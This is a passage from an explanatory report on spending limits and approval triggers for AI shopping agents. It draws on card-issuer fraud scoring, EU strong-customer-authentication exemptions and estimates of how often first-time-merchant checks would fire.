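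| Paint ($70), rollers ($45) and a ladder ($90) from three shops, one request | All pass | All pass | All pass | Rollers and ladder pause |
| Groceries from one shop on Monday ($60) and Thursday ($55), separate requests | Both pass | Both pass | Thursday's order pauses | Both pass |
| One $40 order from a fake shop | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Longer windows cause more false alarms on groceries. A seven-day merchant total catches the delayed shelf purchase but also pauses an ordinary second grocery order. A 30-day total would pause almost every regular grocery order. The user could set a higher limit for the grocer, but choosing a sensible one requires the purchase history that a fixed limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

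A task total avoids this false alarm because the two grocery orders belong to different requests. It also catches the painting supplies, which no merchant total can. It is therefore the better defence against accidental splitting, although it pauses the painting job twice. A platform could reduce that to one prompt by showing the user the expected cost of the whole job when it pauses the purchase of the rollers, and asking for approval of the remaining items together.

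Neither total stops the first part of a split purchase. The agent has already paid for the lamp by the time the rule pauses the shelf order. The rule limits the agent to $100 of unapproved spending per group, but it can't undo the first order, and the lamp may be no use to the user without the shelf.

The designer must also decide which purchases count towards a shop's weekly total. If a user approves a $180 order and it counts, every later order from that shop will pause for the rest of the week. Counting only purchases that went through without approval avoids those extra prompts and still keeps unapproved spending within the limit.

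A task total depends on knowing which request each purchase belongs to. The agent platform has that information, but a wallet or issuer normally doesn't. AP2's total budget can serve as a task total if the user signs a separate mandate for each request, although a purchase that exceeds the budget is refused instead of paused. The platform's own software should attach the label that links a purchase to a request. If the agent could choose the label, a faulty or hijacked agent could reset the total by presenting each purchase as a new task. A cumulative cap on all the agent's spending would still limit the damage, because it needs no labels and does not depend on the seller's name.

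## How do card issuers decide that a payment looks unusual?

A fixed limit depends only on the amount. Card issuers have long combined the amount with other facts about a payment to calculate a fraud score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. *Mining personal banking data to detect fraud* cites a commercial design by HNC Software from 1992. A fraud score is an anomaly trigger that uses far more data than a shopping agent has, but issuers built it to catch stolen cards, and an agent's bad purchase often involves no theft.

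### From the authorisation request to the score

An authorisation request describes the payment in a few fields. The review *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) lists the merchant code, account number, type of card, type of purchase, client name, amount and date. Few of these values are suspicious on their own, so the scoring system calculates features, which are numbers that compare the payment with the card's history.

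Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner used every day. Its features include the cardholder's average spending per week or month, the number of payments that day or in the same shop, and the location of recent purchases. HNC's design also used the times of day and days of the week when the customer usually made payments.

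Suppose a thief copies the example shopper's card and spends $210 in an electronics shop. The features might look like this, with invented figures:

| Feature | What it measures | This payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recency | Time since the card last paid this merchant | Never paid it before |
| Frequency | Payments in the last hour | Third, when the shopper averages one every day and a half |
| Amount | Size compared with past purchases | 7 times the $30 median |
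| Distance | Miles and minutes since the previous purchase | 600 miles in 40 minutes |
| Merchant risk | Share of all cards' payments to this merchant that proved fraudulent | 3%, against 0.1% for merchants in general |

A cardholder's own history can mislead when everyone's spending changes at once. *Plastic card fraud detection using peer group analysis* (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2008) applies a method that compares an account with others that have behaved similarly and flags it when it departs strongly from them. A jump in toy purchases in December looks odd compared with the shopper's own autumn spending, but it looks normal when similar cardholders are also buying more toys.

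The issuer then combines these features into a single score. Investigators can write rules to do this. In an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, a payment scores 0.95 if the previous one was made on a different continent less than an hour earlier. Such rules catch only patterns that investigators already know, so most systems also use a classifier, software that finds patterns in past payments labelled fraudulent or legitimate. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used a random forest of 100 decision trees. Each tree puts the payment through a series of yes-or-no tests, and the score combines the results of all the trees.

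A classifier is useful because it can combine several features, and one unusual feature is rarely strong evidence of fraud. Suppose that 1,000 of every million payments are fraudulent, and that 80% of the fraudulent payments and 10% of the legitimate ones go to merchants the cardholder has never used. That makes 800 fraudulent and 99,900 legitimate payments to new merchants, so a payment to a new merchant has only a 0.8% chance of being fraudulent. Now suppose that 25% of those fraudulent payments, but only 0.1% of those legitimate ones, are the cardholder's third in an hour. About 200 fraudulent and 100 legitimate payments have both features, so a payment with both has a 67% chance of being fraudulent.

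Cardholders also often buy from merchants that a model would not have predicted. In *TREASURE*, Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained a Visa model on a sample of about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The model's top prediction for a cardholder's next merchant was correct 14% of the time, and its top prediction for the merchant's category was correct 43% of the time. A trigger that flagged every purchase that differed from the top prediction would therefore flag most purchases.

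The issuer turns the score into a decision by choosing cut-offs. It might approve payments that score below 0.2, decline those above 0.8, and ask the cardholder to confirm those in between. Lower cut-offs catch more fraud but cause more false declines, which lead to lost sales and customers. Bolton and Hand describe the choice as a commercial compromise, since an issuer can reduce fraud as far as it likes if it pays for the extra checks.

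A fraud score can prevent more if it is calculated before the payment is approved. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, only basic checks and a few simple blocking rules ran before approval. The score came afterwards, so the first fraudulent payment often went through, and the alert protected the money still on the card. Newer systems can score a payment before deciding on it. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Ant International, a payment platform rather than a card issuer. The system retrieves the past payments of the user, card and device in 50 to 60 milliseconds and has to reach a decision within 250 milliseconds.

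### Why fraud scores are hard to train

Fraud is very rare. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied two sets of online card payments by Europeans. Fraud made up 0.19% of about 22 million payments from 2013 to 2014 and 0.24% of about 55 million from 2014 to 2015. Accuracy is a useless measure at such rates. Bolton and Hand point out that if one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, software that approves everything is wrong only 0.1% of the time but catches no fraud. To deal with the imbalance between fraudulent and legitimate payments, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained each decision tree on all the fraudulent payments and a small random sample of the legitimate ones.

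The correct labels also arrive late, because some cardholders rarely check their statements and disputes take time to process. A payment that nobody disputes counts as legitimate after a set period, such as a month, so a fraud that the cardholder never notices enters the training data as a normal purchase. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that a real system had blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one more payment within a day of the first fraud.

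Investigators provide faster labels by calling cardholders about suspicious payments, but they can handle only a few alerts. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed a team that checks 100 cards a day, while their larger data set averaged about 185,000 payments a day. The team checks only payments that already scored high, so it learns little about frauds that looked ordinary. *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal to have language models carry out these investigations, describes much the same process, in which a high score alerts an analyst and the findings become new rules or training data.

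Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that when a single classifier learns from both investigators' findings and delayed labels, the findings have too little influence, even though they are the better labels, because millions of old payments far outnumber them. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of label and averaged the two scores. On the larger data set, an average of 37 of the 100 cards flagged each day had really been defrauded, compared with 25 when a single classifier used both kinds of label.

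Spending habits and thieves' methods also change faster than the models do. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *PersonaAgent* that a new release of one of Visa's detection models usually takes at least several months, because each release has to be integrated and validated. They left the models unchanged and added a record of how cards, merchants, categories and locations have recently behaved, which can be rebuilt every week. A small extra program uses this record to adjust the score. In live use, this approach improved Visa's main business measure by 9% to 14%, but the definition of that measure is confidential.

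An agent can't train a classifier on one person's purchases, because if it learned only from the example shopper, it would wait about four years for its first bad example. A personal agent has to rely on hand-written triggers or a model trained on many other people's purchases.

### How many legitimate payments current systems flag

The card industry calls a legitimate payment flagged as fraud a false positive. "False-positive ratio" can mean the number of legitimate payments flagged for each fraudulent one caught, or the share of all legitimate payments that are flagged, which corresponds to the false-alarm rate. Either measure can count cards instead of payments.

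A system with a low false-positive rate can still flag many more legitimate payments than frauds. In an example from Bolton and Hand, a system correctly identifies 99% of frauds and 99% of legitimate payments, so its false-positive rate is 1%. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, then out of 100,000 payments the system flags 99 of the 100 frauds and 999 legitimate payments, or about ten false positives for each fraud caught.

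Few companies publish enough to calculate either figure. *PRAGMA* (2026) describes a model that the financial company Revolut trained on 24 billion customer events. It reports that the largest version improved recall by 64.7% and precision by 16.7% over Revolut's earlier fraud model. These gains are relative, so precision could have risen from 5% to 5.8%, or from 50% to 58%. Yeh and colleagues report that TREASURE outperformed Visa's deployed system by 111% in an offline test, but they don't disclose the measure.

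Ant International is more open. From June to August 2026, three of its models scored live payments without intervening, so the company could later see which payments had gone bad. Ant is prepared to intervene in 0.5% of payments, so it measured the share of bad payments that each model ranked among its riskiest 0.5%. The new model caught 29.79%, an earlier neural network 16.52%, and an older model based on decision trees 7.39%. When the models began making real decisions in August, the new model's rate of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was about 28% lower than the tree-based model's.

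Han and colleagues do not give the share of payments that went bad, which is needed to calculate the false positives, so the table assumes one in 1,000 for Ant's models.

| System | What it flags | Share of flags that are fraud | False positives per fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolton and Hand's example | About 1.1% of payments | 9% | 10 |
| Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, counting cards | 100 cards a day | 37% | 1.7 |
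| Ant's tree-based model | 0.5% of payments | 1.5% | 67 |
| Ant's new model | 0.5% of payments | 6% | 16 |

The new model's false positives depend on the assumed fraud rate. The 16 would fall to about 7 if two payments in 1,000 went bad, and rise to about 83 if one in 5,000 did. Ant's figures may also look worse than those of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues because Ant flags more. A team that checks 100 cards a day looks only at the most obvious cases, and would miss many of the roughly 440 fraudulent payments a day in the larger data set. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also report a higher precision, 77%, when they count payments instead of cards, because a thief often uses the same card several times and each payment counts as another correct alert.

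Precision from a test sample can be misleading for a similar reason. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested its method on 16,140 payments, of which 813, or about 5%, were fraudulent. The researchers kept all the known frauds but only some of the legitimate payments, and they warn that the resulting precision doesn't describe real traffic. A classifier that catches 75% of frauds and flags 1% of legitimate payments would have a precision of 80% on such a sample, but 7% if one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent.

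A trigger that paused the riskiest 0.5% of purchases would interrupt the example shopper about once every ten months. At that level, even Ant's new model, which had far more data than a personal agent has, missed 70% of bad payments.

### What the rest of the network knows about a merchant

Much of a fraud score's predictive power comes from data on other people's payments. An issuer can see how a merchant behaves with all of the issuer's cardholders, and a card network can see this across many banks. Fang and colleagues report that Visa's network had 4.9 billion cards and other payment credentials, more than 175 million merchant locations and 329 billion transactions in its 2025 financial year.

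Suppose the example shopper's agent finds a water filter at two shops that the shopper has never used. One is a hardware chain that took payments from 400,000 cards last month, with hardly any disputes. The other opened five days ago and has taken 60 payments, mostly from cards issued abroad. A novelty trigger in a personal agent would pause both purchases, though the card network's records show that only the second shop is new. The pause at the hardware chain would almost certainly be a false alarm.

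The network also has trouble judging very new merchants. The system that Fang and colleagues describe sorts merchants into 56 groups by behaviour, such as how widely they sell across locations, the usual size of their payments and any known frauds. It judges a shop with few payments partly by its group's record. It gives a shop it has never seen the record of its broader group of merchant categories, so on its first day a fake hardware shop looks much like any other hardware shop. Disputes may take weeks to expose the fake shop, and it may have closed by then. Yeh and colleagues point to the codes that banks return when they decline a payment as a faster source of evidence.

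An agent platform with millions of users could keep a similar record of merchants, but it would cover only purchases made through its agents. For other purchases, it would need information from a payment company. The Agentic Commerce Protocol already attaches risk signals to requests for a payment token, but these go from the agent's side to the payment company. The platform would need a signal from the payment company before deciding whether to ask the user.

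### An unauthorised payer and an unwanted purchase

A fraud score mainly estimates whether someone is using the card without the cardholder's permission. When the user's own agent buys the wrong thing, the payer is authorised but the purchase is still unwanted. Hogan Lovells' *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers* describes a case in which an agent told to buy one brand buys a convincing look-alike from a spoof seller. The law firm writes that the authorisation can be "technically valid" while being "substantively wrong".

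A low fraud score can be misleading in such a case. Suppose the look-alike is a pair of headphones for $95. The payment token is valid, the user approved the agent with a fingerprint, and the device has made dozens of good purchases. These facts lower the score because they are good evidence that the card isn't stolen. But they would be the same whether the headphones were real or fake, so they don't show whether the user wants them. The price is only about three times the shopper's median, and a new merchant alone is weak evidence of fraud, so the issuer approves the payment.

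Retraining on agents' purchases would not solve the problem by itself, because the labels don't record whether the user wanted the purchase. If the user is unhappy with the headphones but keeps them, nobody disputes the payment and it enters the training data as legitimate. Over time, the classifier would treat the agent's typical mistakes as normal. If the user does dispute the payment, it may be labelled as fraud even though it came from a genuine device with a genuine token. Hogan Lovells also expects some customers to claim falsely that "my agent did it" to get a refund, which would cause good purchases to be labelled as fraud. A platform that wanted to predict unwanted purchases would have to collect its own labels, such as returns, cancellations and purchases that users reject when asked.

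Some features still help even if the overall score doesn't. The table gives the likely value of each feature in three situations.

| Feature | Thief with a stolen card | Agent deceived by a fake shop | Agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid token and known device | Useful, because they are often missing | None, because they are present | None, because they are present |
| Distance from the last purchase | Strong in a physical shop | None | None |
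| Frequency | Strong, because thieves spend quickly | Weak for a single order | Useful for duplicate orders |
| Amount | Useful | Useful only if the shop charges a lot | Useful for wrong quantities |
| Merchant category | Useful for goods that are easy to resell | Weak, because the shop claims to sell what the user asked for | Useful if the agent buys the wrong kind of product |
| Merchant's record with other cards | Useful | Strong once the shop has a record | Weak, because the seller is usually honest |

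The first row can also fail against theft. Hogan Lovells warns that a criminal who takes over a user's account with the agent provider can reach every merchant account the agent uses, along with the saved cards. Those payments would also carry genuine credentials, but the thief would probably still spend quickly and choose goods that are easy to resell. Frequency, amount and category would therefore remain useful signals, although an agent that shops at odd hours or in batches will change what counts as normal for them.

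For detecting fake shops, the merchant's record is the most useful information that issuers and networks have and a personal agent lacks. For catching the agent's own mistakes, the most useful information is the user's request and the items in the cart, which the agent has but an issuer normally doesn't receive. Hogan Lovells recommends extra checks for high-risk categories, unusual changes of delivery address and rapid retries. A merchant or an agent platform can apply all of these without knowing the card's wider history.

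## How does European payment law combine a fraud score with an amount ceiling?

European Union law requires a strong identity check for most online payments. A bank can skip the check on a payment that looks low-risk, but only up to a ceiling that depends on the bank's recent fraud rate. The rule therefore combines an anomaly trigger with a limit on the amount.

### Strong customer authentication

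The identity check comes from the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which calls it strong customer authentication. The payer must prove their identity with at least two independent elements of different kinds, such as a password, their phone or a fingerprint, so a copied card number alone is not enough.

For an online payment, the check must also produce a code that is valid for one amount and one payee. If a shop raises the price from €60 to €90 after the customer approves, the code no longer matches. This works like a cart-change trigger for the amount and payee, but a shop could still swap the item without affecting the code.

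*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017), which has applied since September 14, 2019, contains the exemptions. They allow payment service providers to skip the check but don't require them to. These providers include card issuers and acquirers (the companies that collect card payments for merchants).

### A ceiling that depends on the fraud rate

Article 18 of the regulation, *Transaction risk analysis*, contains the exemption for low-risk online payments. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) lists the highest fraud rate a provider may have at each ceiling, called the reference fraud rate.

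| Largest payment that can skip the check | Reference fraud rate, online card payments | Reference fraud rate, online bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.04% can skip the check on card payments up to €250, while one with a rate of 0.08% can skip it only up to €100. A provider above 0.13% can't use the exemption for cards at all. No provider can use it above €500, however low its fraud rate.

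The ceiling rises fivefold from the lowest level to the highest, while the permitted card fraud rate falls to a thirteenth of its initial value. If payments at each ceiling were fraudulent at the permitted rate, the average loss would be 13 cents on a €100 payment, 15 cents on a €250 payment and 5 cents on a €500 payment. Providers can therefore exempt larger payments without much larger average losses.

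### Testing one payment

The provider must also analyse each payment in real time and find none of six warning signs. Suppose the example shopper orders a €140 coffee machine online with a European card, and the issuer's card fraud rate is 0.04%. The table applies the conditions of Article 18, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris.

| Condition | The coffee machine |
|---|---|
| Fraud rate no higher than the reference rate | 0.04%, against 0.06% for payments up to €250 |
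| Amount within the ceiling | €140, against €250 |
| No abnormal spending or behaviour | Almost five times the €30 median, but the shopper has made a few larger purchases |
| No unusual information about the device or software | The shopper's usual phone |
| No malware during the session | None found |
| No known fraud scenario | No match |
| No abnormal location of the payer | At home |
| No high-risk location of the payee | A domestic shop |

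The issuer can skip the check. If the same order came from a new phone in another country, the shopper would have to authenticate even though the amount is still under the ceiling. The shopper would also have to authenticate an otherwise normal order of €260.

The condition on abnormal spending is the closest to a novelty or anomaly trigger, and also the vaguest. The regulation requires providers to consider the customer's past spending and to combine the risk factors into a score for each payment. It does not define how unusual a purchase must be to count as abnormal, or which score is too high, so one issuer might accept the coffee machine and another might not. However, a provider that sets its cut-off too loosely will have more fraud, and may lose the exemption if its fraud rate exceeds the reference rate.

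### How a provider earns and loses the exemption

Article 19, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Calculation of fraud rates*, defines the fraud rate as the value of unauthorised or fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of the same type. The rate is calculated over a rolling 90 days, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules. A fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money. Because the rate is based on value, one fraudulent payment of €2,000 counts as much as 40 fraudulent payments of €50.

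Each rate covers authenticated payments and exempted ones together, which can hide a weak fraud score. Suppose an issuer processes €50 million of online card payments in 90 days:

| Payments | Value | Fraud | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated | €40 million | €4,000 | 0.01% |
| Exempted | €10 million | €16,000 | 0.16% |
| All | €50 million | €20,000 | 0.04% |

The exempted payments have 16 times the fraud rate of the others and would not qualify for even the €100 ceiling on their own. The issuer can still exempt payments up to €250 because its overall fraud rate is 0.04%. The rule limits a provider's overall fraud rate but doesn't test whether the payments the provider calls low-risk are low-risk.

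Providers needed a qualifying fraud rate on the day the regulation took effect to use the exemption, because there was no transitional period. The EBA confirmed in another answer that only the provider using the exemption needs a qualifying rate, because an issuer is not expected to know the acquirer's rate.

Under Article 20, a provider whose fraud rate rises above the reference rate must report this to its national supervisor immediately. If the rate stays too high for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption at that level until its rate has been back within the limit for one quarter. An issuer whose card fraud rate rose from 0.04% to 0.08% for two quarters would lose the exemption for payments between €100 and €250 but keep it for smaller ones.

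About six months can therefore pass before a provider has to stop, and longer if cardholders are slow to report fraud. In the meantime, under PSD2, if the provider did not require strong authentication, customers bear no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently. This gives the company that decides to skip the check a financial reason to decide carefully, although an issuer and an acquirer may divide the loss.

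### Small payments and trusted payees

The same regulation has two simpler exemptions. Under the low-value exemption in Article 16, an online payment can skip the check if it is no more than €30 and the customer's earlier online payments since the last check either total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

Suppose a customer makes a series of €28 payments and the provider uses the running total. The first four go through without a check. They total €112, which is over the €100 limit, so the customer must authenticate the fifth, and the total resets. A thief could take at most €130 between checks, since a payment of up to €30 can still go through when the earlier ones total €100.

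Article 13 lets customers set up a list of trusted beneficiaries through their bank. The customer must pass the strong check to create or change the list, but payments to anyone on it can then skip the check, whatever the amount. A first-time merchant trigger usually treats a shop as familiar after one purchase. Under Article 13, a shop becomes trusted only when the customer adds it, so an agent's purchase from a fake shop would not make that shop trusted.

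| Exemption | What the provider checks | Largest payment | Does the customer's past spending matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | The amount, and the total or number of payments since the last check | €30 | No |
| Trusted beneficiary | Whether the customer has listed the payee | None | No |
| Low risk | The provider's fraud rate, the amount and the warning signs | €100, €250 or €500 | Yes |

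A provider needs only one exemption to skip the authentication check. A €15 payment that doesn't fit the customer's usual spending can't use the low-risk exemption, but it may still qualify as low-value. A €900 furniture order is too large for the low-risk exemption, but the provider can skip the check because the shop is on the customer's list of trusted payees.

### What the fraud figures show

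The EBA (2025) and the European Central Bank (ECB) reported that payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. The fraud rate remained about 0.002% of the value of all payments. It is misleading to compare this rate with the reference rates, all of which are higher, because €4.2 billion of fraud at 0.002% implies total payments of about €210 trillion, most of which must be large transfers rather than shopping.

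The law firm A&O Shearman puts card fraud at €1.3 billion in 2024. For fraudulent bank transfers, it gives €2.5 billion in *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* but €2.2 billion in *EBA and ECB joint report on payment fraud* (2025).

The EBA and the ECB concluded that strong authentication still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop, especially on cards. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) describes card payments with strong authentication as far less vulnerable, and reports fraud rates 17 times higher on some cross-border card payments.

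These findings are good evidence for strong authentication but weak evidence about the low-risk exemption. Payments made without strong authentication include low-value payments, payments to trusted payees and payments outside the rules, as well as those a provider judged low-risk. Providers also choose which payments to exempt, so if the low-risk exemption works, exempted payments should have less fraud than authenticated ones even if skipping authentication makes each of them slightly riskier. A fair test would require authentication on a random half of the payments that qualify for the exemption.

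A&O Shearman suggests that criminals may be exploiting the exemptions, because fraudulent card payments far outnumber fraudulent payments by other methods. But people also use cards for many small purchases, so the number of frauds alone doesn't show that criminals are exploiting the exemptions.

Strong authentication is also less useful against a growing kind of fraud in which criminals manipulate the payer into making the payment, because the real customer passes the check.

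### The new regulation and software agents

A Payment Services Regulation is due to replace these rules. Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic affairs committee then backed the regulation by 45 votes to two (The Paypers, *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, 2026). Parliament has provisionally scheduled its final vote for December 14, 2026. Most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029.

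The Council of the EU published a compromise text in April 2026 that leaves strong authentication largely unchanged. The text gives the EBA a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new technical standards. The standards must specify what counts as a low-risk payment, how providers calculate fraud rates and how auditors check them, so the present ceilings and reference rates may change.

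The text would also require providers to monitor payments before executing them, partly to detect behaviour that is atypical for the customer. Providers that failed to do so would have to refund fraudulent payments in full. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, providers must also offer customers spending limits. Under the compromise text, a customer who raised such a limit online would have to pass the strong check. The same rule would be sensible for an agent's limit.

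The articles on authentication do not mention software agents, so general rules apply. Merchants can charge a card without the customer's involvement in some cases, such as a monthly subscription. These charges are called merchant-initiated transactions (MITs). Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that an agent's purchase doesn't qualify, because the customer triggers the payment by telling the agent to buy something and has usually given permission to the agent, not to the merchant that receives the money. A merchant can label the purchase as "Other payment" in 3D Secure, but the label doesn't change its legal status. The remaining option is for the customer to give a standing permission to the merchant itself. This is one practitioner's reading of a text that is not yet law.

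The requirement for a code tied to one amount and one payee also seems hard to meet when an agent buys while the user is absent. In AP2's human-absent mode, the user signs in advance, but that signature probably would not count as strong authentication of the later payment. The user would then have to authenticate the finished checkout, or the provider would need an exemption. The low-risk exemption may be hard to use if the agent runs in a data centre, because its device and location could look abnormal on every purchase.

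### What an agent provider would have to measure

European payment law lets a provider skip a prompt only if its measured error rate is low enough, and only for payments up to a certain amount. An agent provider could adopt a similar rule by letting the agent buy without asking up to a ceiling that rises as the agent's error rate falls, while still pausing unusual purchases.

For an AI agent, the error to count is an unwanted purchase rather than fraud. Returns and complaints reveal only some unwanted purchases, so the provider would also need to ask a random sample of users, after delivery, whether the purchase was what they had asked for. Unwanted purchases should count even if refunded, as fraud does under Article 19 even if the money is recovered.

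The provider should calculate separate rates for purchases that users approved and purchases that went through without a prompt. A combined rate could hide errors in the unprompted group, as in the issuer example above. It could also overstate the agent's accuracy by leaving out mistakes that users caught. If users reject one proposed purchase in 50 and approve only those they want, none of the completed purchases are unwanted, but 2% would be without prompts. The provider therefore has to count rejections when deciding whether to remove a prompt.

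It also takes many purchases to show that a rate is low. If a sample contains no unwanted purchases, the true rate is below about three divided by the sample size, with 95% confidence. The provider would need about 2,300 purchases without an error to show a rate below 0.13%, 5,000 for 0.06% and 30,000 for 0.01%. The example shopper would take almost ten years to make 2,300 purchases, while 1,000 such users on a platform would make 20,000 a month. Measuring the rate by value instead of by number of purchases would require a larger sample, because a few expensive mistakes can change it.

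If one in 1,000 of the example shopper's purchases is unwanted, and unwanted purchases are of average size, the error rate is 0.1%. At that rate, the European card table would allow purchases up to €100 without a prompt, but would not raise the ceiling to €250. The European figures apply to payment fraud, however, and a provider might accept a higher rate for goods that are easy to return.

A pooled rate can hide differences between kinds of purchase. An agent might be almost always right about groceries and often wrong about flights, yet have a good overall rate because it orders groceries so often. European law already separates cards from bank transfers, and an agent provider could likewise set a ceiling for each kind of purchase. The provider would also need an outside auditor, because a company that benefits from fewer prompts has a reason to undercount its own mistakes.

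## Should every first purchase from a new merchant or in a new category wait for approval?

A first-time merchant trigger is looser than Europe's list of trusted payees, because one approved purchase is usually enough to make a seller familiar. The example shopper would face about two pauses a month, almost all for purchases they wanted. Companies have a stricter rule for new suppliers, but they make it manageable by checking each supplier once, before anyone needs to buy from it. An agent platform can copy part of this approach.

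### How often a first-time merchant trigger fires

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next item in a series is of a kind not seen before. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) defines it as the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953, building on his wartime work with Alan Turing.

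Suppose a record holds ten purchases: five from a grocer, three from a pharmacy, one from a florist and one from a bicycle shop. The chance that the eleventh purchase comes from a new merchant is about 20%, because two of the ten purchases came from merchants that appear only once. If any one purchase were removed from the record and treated as the next one, its merchant would look new only if it were the florist or the bicycle shop.

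In the example shopper's record, 24 merchants appear exactly once in 240 purchases, so the estimated chance that the next purchase is from a new merchant is 24/240, or 10%. At 20 purchases a month, the trigger fires about twice a month.

Rajaraman and colleagues also give a formula for the expected squared error of the estimate. For large samples it is approximately

(1/n) × [2Φ₂/n + (Φ₁/n)(1 − Φ₁/n)]

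where n is the number of purchases, Φ₁ the number of merchants seen once and Φ₂ the number seen twice. If 12 of the shopper's merchants appear twice, this comes to (1/240) × (0.10 + 0.09), or about 0.0008. The square root, 2.8 percentage points, is the typical size of the error. The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, or roughly one and a half to two and a half pauses a month. The estimate also runs slightly high on average, by less than 1/n according to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), but for 240 purchases that is under half a percentage point.

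The method assumes that each purchase is an independent draw from fixed habits, but purchases are often related and habits change. Someone who moves house may need a locksmith, a curtain shop and a paint supplier in one week. The agent might still average two pauses a month, but with none for six weeks and then five in a few days.

### What card records show about new shops

Krumme, Llorente and colleagues (2013), in *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns*, studied card accounts at one North American and one European financial institution. They kept accounts that made 50 to 120 purchases a month at 10 to 50 different shops. Each shop must have had a first purchase, so dividing the number of shops by the number of purchases roughly estimates how often a new-merchant trigger would fire.

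| | North American accounts | European accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6 months | 11 months |
| Median number of shops used | 64 | 101 |
| Purchases in the period | 300 to 720 | 550 to 1,320 |
| First purchases as a share of all purchases | 9% to 21% | 8% to 18% |
| First purchases per month | 11 | 9 |

The example shopper's 10% is near the low end of both ranges. The rates in the table are too high for a shopper with an established purchase history, because the count starts from an empty record, so even the weekly grocer counts as new once. The study may also count two branches of one chain as two shops. Even so, an agent that handled all of a person's card spending could pause several times a month under this rule.

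The reason is that people do much of their shopping at places they rarely use. In the North American data, the favourite shop took about 13% of visits. The share fell regularly with a shop's rank, and the tenth-favourite shop took about 2%. A person who makes 20 purchases a month would use that shop about once every two and a half months. A baseline covering only the last 90 days would have a 30% chance of containing no purchase from it, in which case the trigger would treat a shop the person uses regularly as new. With a 12-month baseline, the chance is below 1%. A first-time merchant trigger therefore needs a long purchase history.

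First purchases should become less frequent as the purchase record grows, but slowly. *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (2016) found that the number of places a person has visited keeps rising, at a decreasing rate. If shops followed the same pattern with a growth exponent of 0.7 (an invented figure), a person who used 100 shops in the first year would add about 62 in the second. Krumme, Cebrian and Pentland (2010) found in *Patterns of Individual Shopping Behavior* that account holders with more than $80,000 a year coming in used a greater variety of shops than those with less than $16,000, so the same trigger would probably interrupt richer users more often.

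### What counts as a new merchant

All these rates depend on recognising a merchant when it appears again, which can be difficult. A shop can have a trading name, a legal name, a web address, a billing name on the card statement and an account number with its payment company. The shop can change any of these, and a new seller can keep using the old ones.

| Situation | What the trigger compares | Result |
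|---|---|---|
| A shop called Brightwater Filters bills as "BWF Holdings" | Shop name against card statements | A familiar shop looks new |
| A shop moves to another payment company | Merchant account number | A familiar shop looks new |
| Thousands of sellers trade on one marketplace | Marketplace's billing name | A new seller looks familiar |
| A payment service puts its own name before the seller's and cuts the rest short | Billing name | Either error |
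| A fake shop uses a web address one letter away from the real one | Approximate match of names | A new seller looks familiar |
| Someone buys an old shop's web address | Web address | A new seller looks familiar |

A designer can reduce false alarms by matching names loosely, so that "Brightwater" and "Brightwater Filters Inc" count as one seller. But loose matching also helps look-alikes. Because "rn" looks much like "m", a person may misread "horneparts.com" as "homeparts.com", and software that allows small differences may also treat them as the same. An exact comparison would distinguish the two addresses, so it is safer to require an exact match on both the web address and the payee, even though this causes some extra pauses when an honest shop changes one of them.

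Marketplaces are the hardest case. If the platform treats a marketplace as a single merchant, one approval covers every seller on it, including those the shopper has never used. If it treats each seller as a separate merchant, the agent pauses more often. For example, if five of the shopper's 20 monthly purchases are on a marketplace and three of those come from new sellers, counting sellers separately would raise the total from two pauses a month to five. The better choice depends largely on how readily the marketplace refunds buyers when a seller cheats. If refunds are dependable, one approval for the whole marketplace is probably enough for cheap goods.

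To avoid many pauses in the first month, a platform could import the user's card history, but this would provide merchants' billing names without their web addresses. The names would need to be matched to addresses by hand or with a directory, and a mistake in the directory would affect every user.

### What counts as a new category

One merchant category code covers everything a seller offers. *Synthesizing Credit Card Transactions* (2019), which simulates card spending, gives Apple the code 5045, so a $19 cable and a $3,000 laptop from Apple could fall in the same category.

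A merchant normally has one category code, so an order with a new code is nearly always from a new merchant. A platform that already pauses for first-time merchants therefore gains almost nothing by adding a trigger for new codes.

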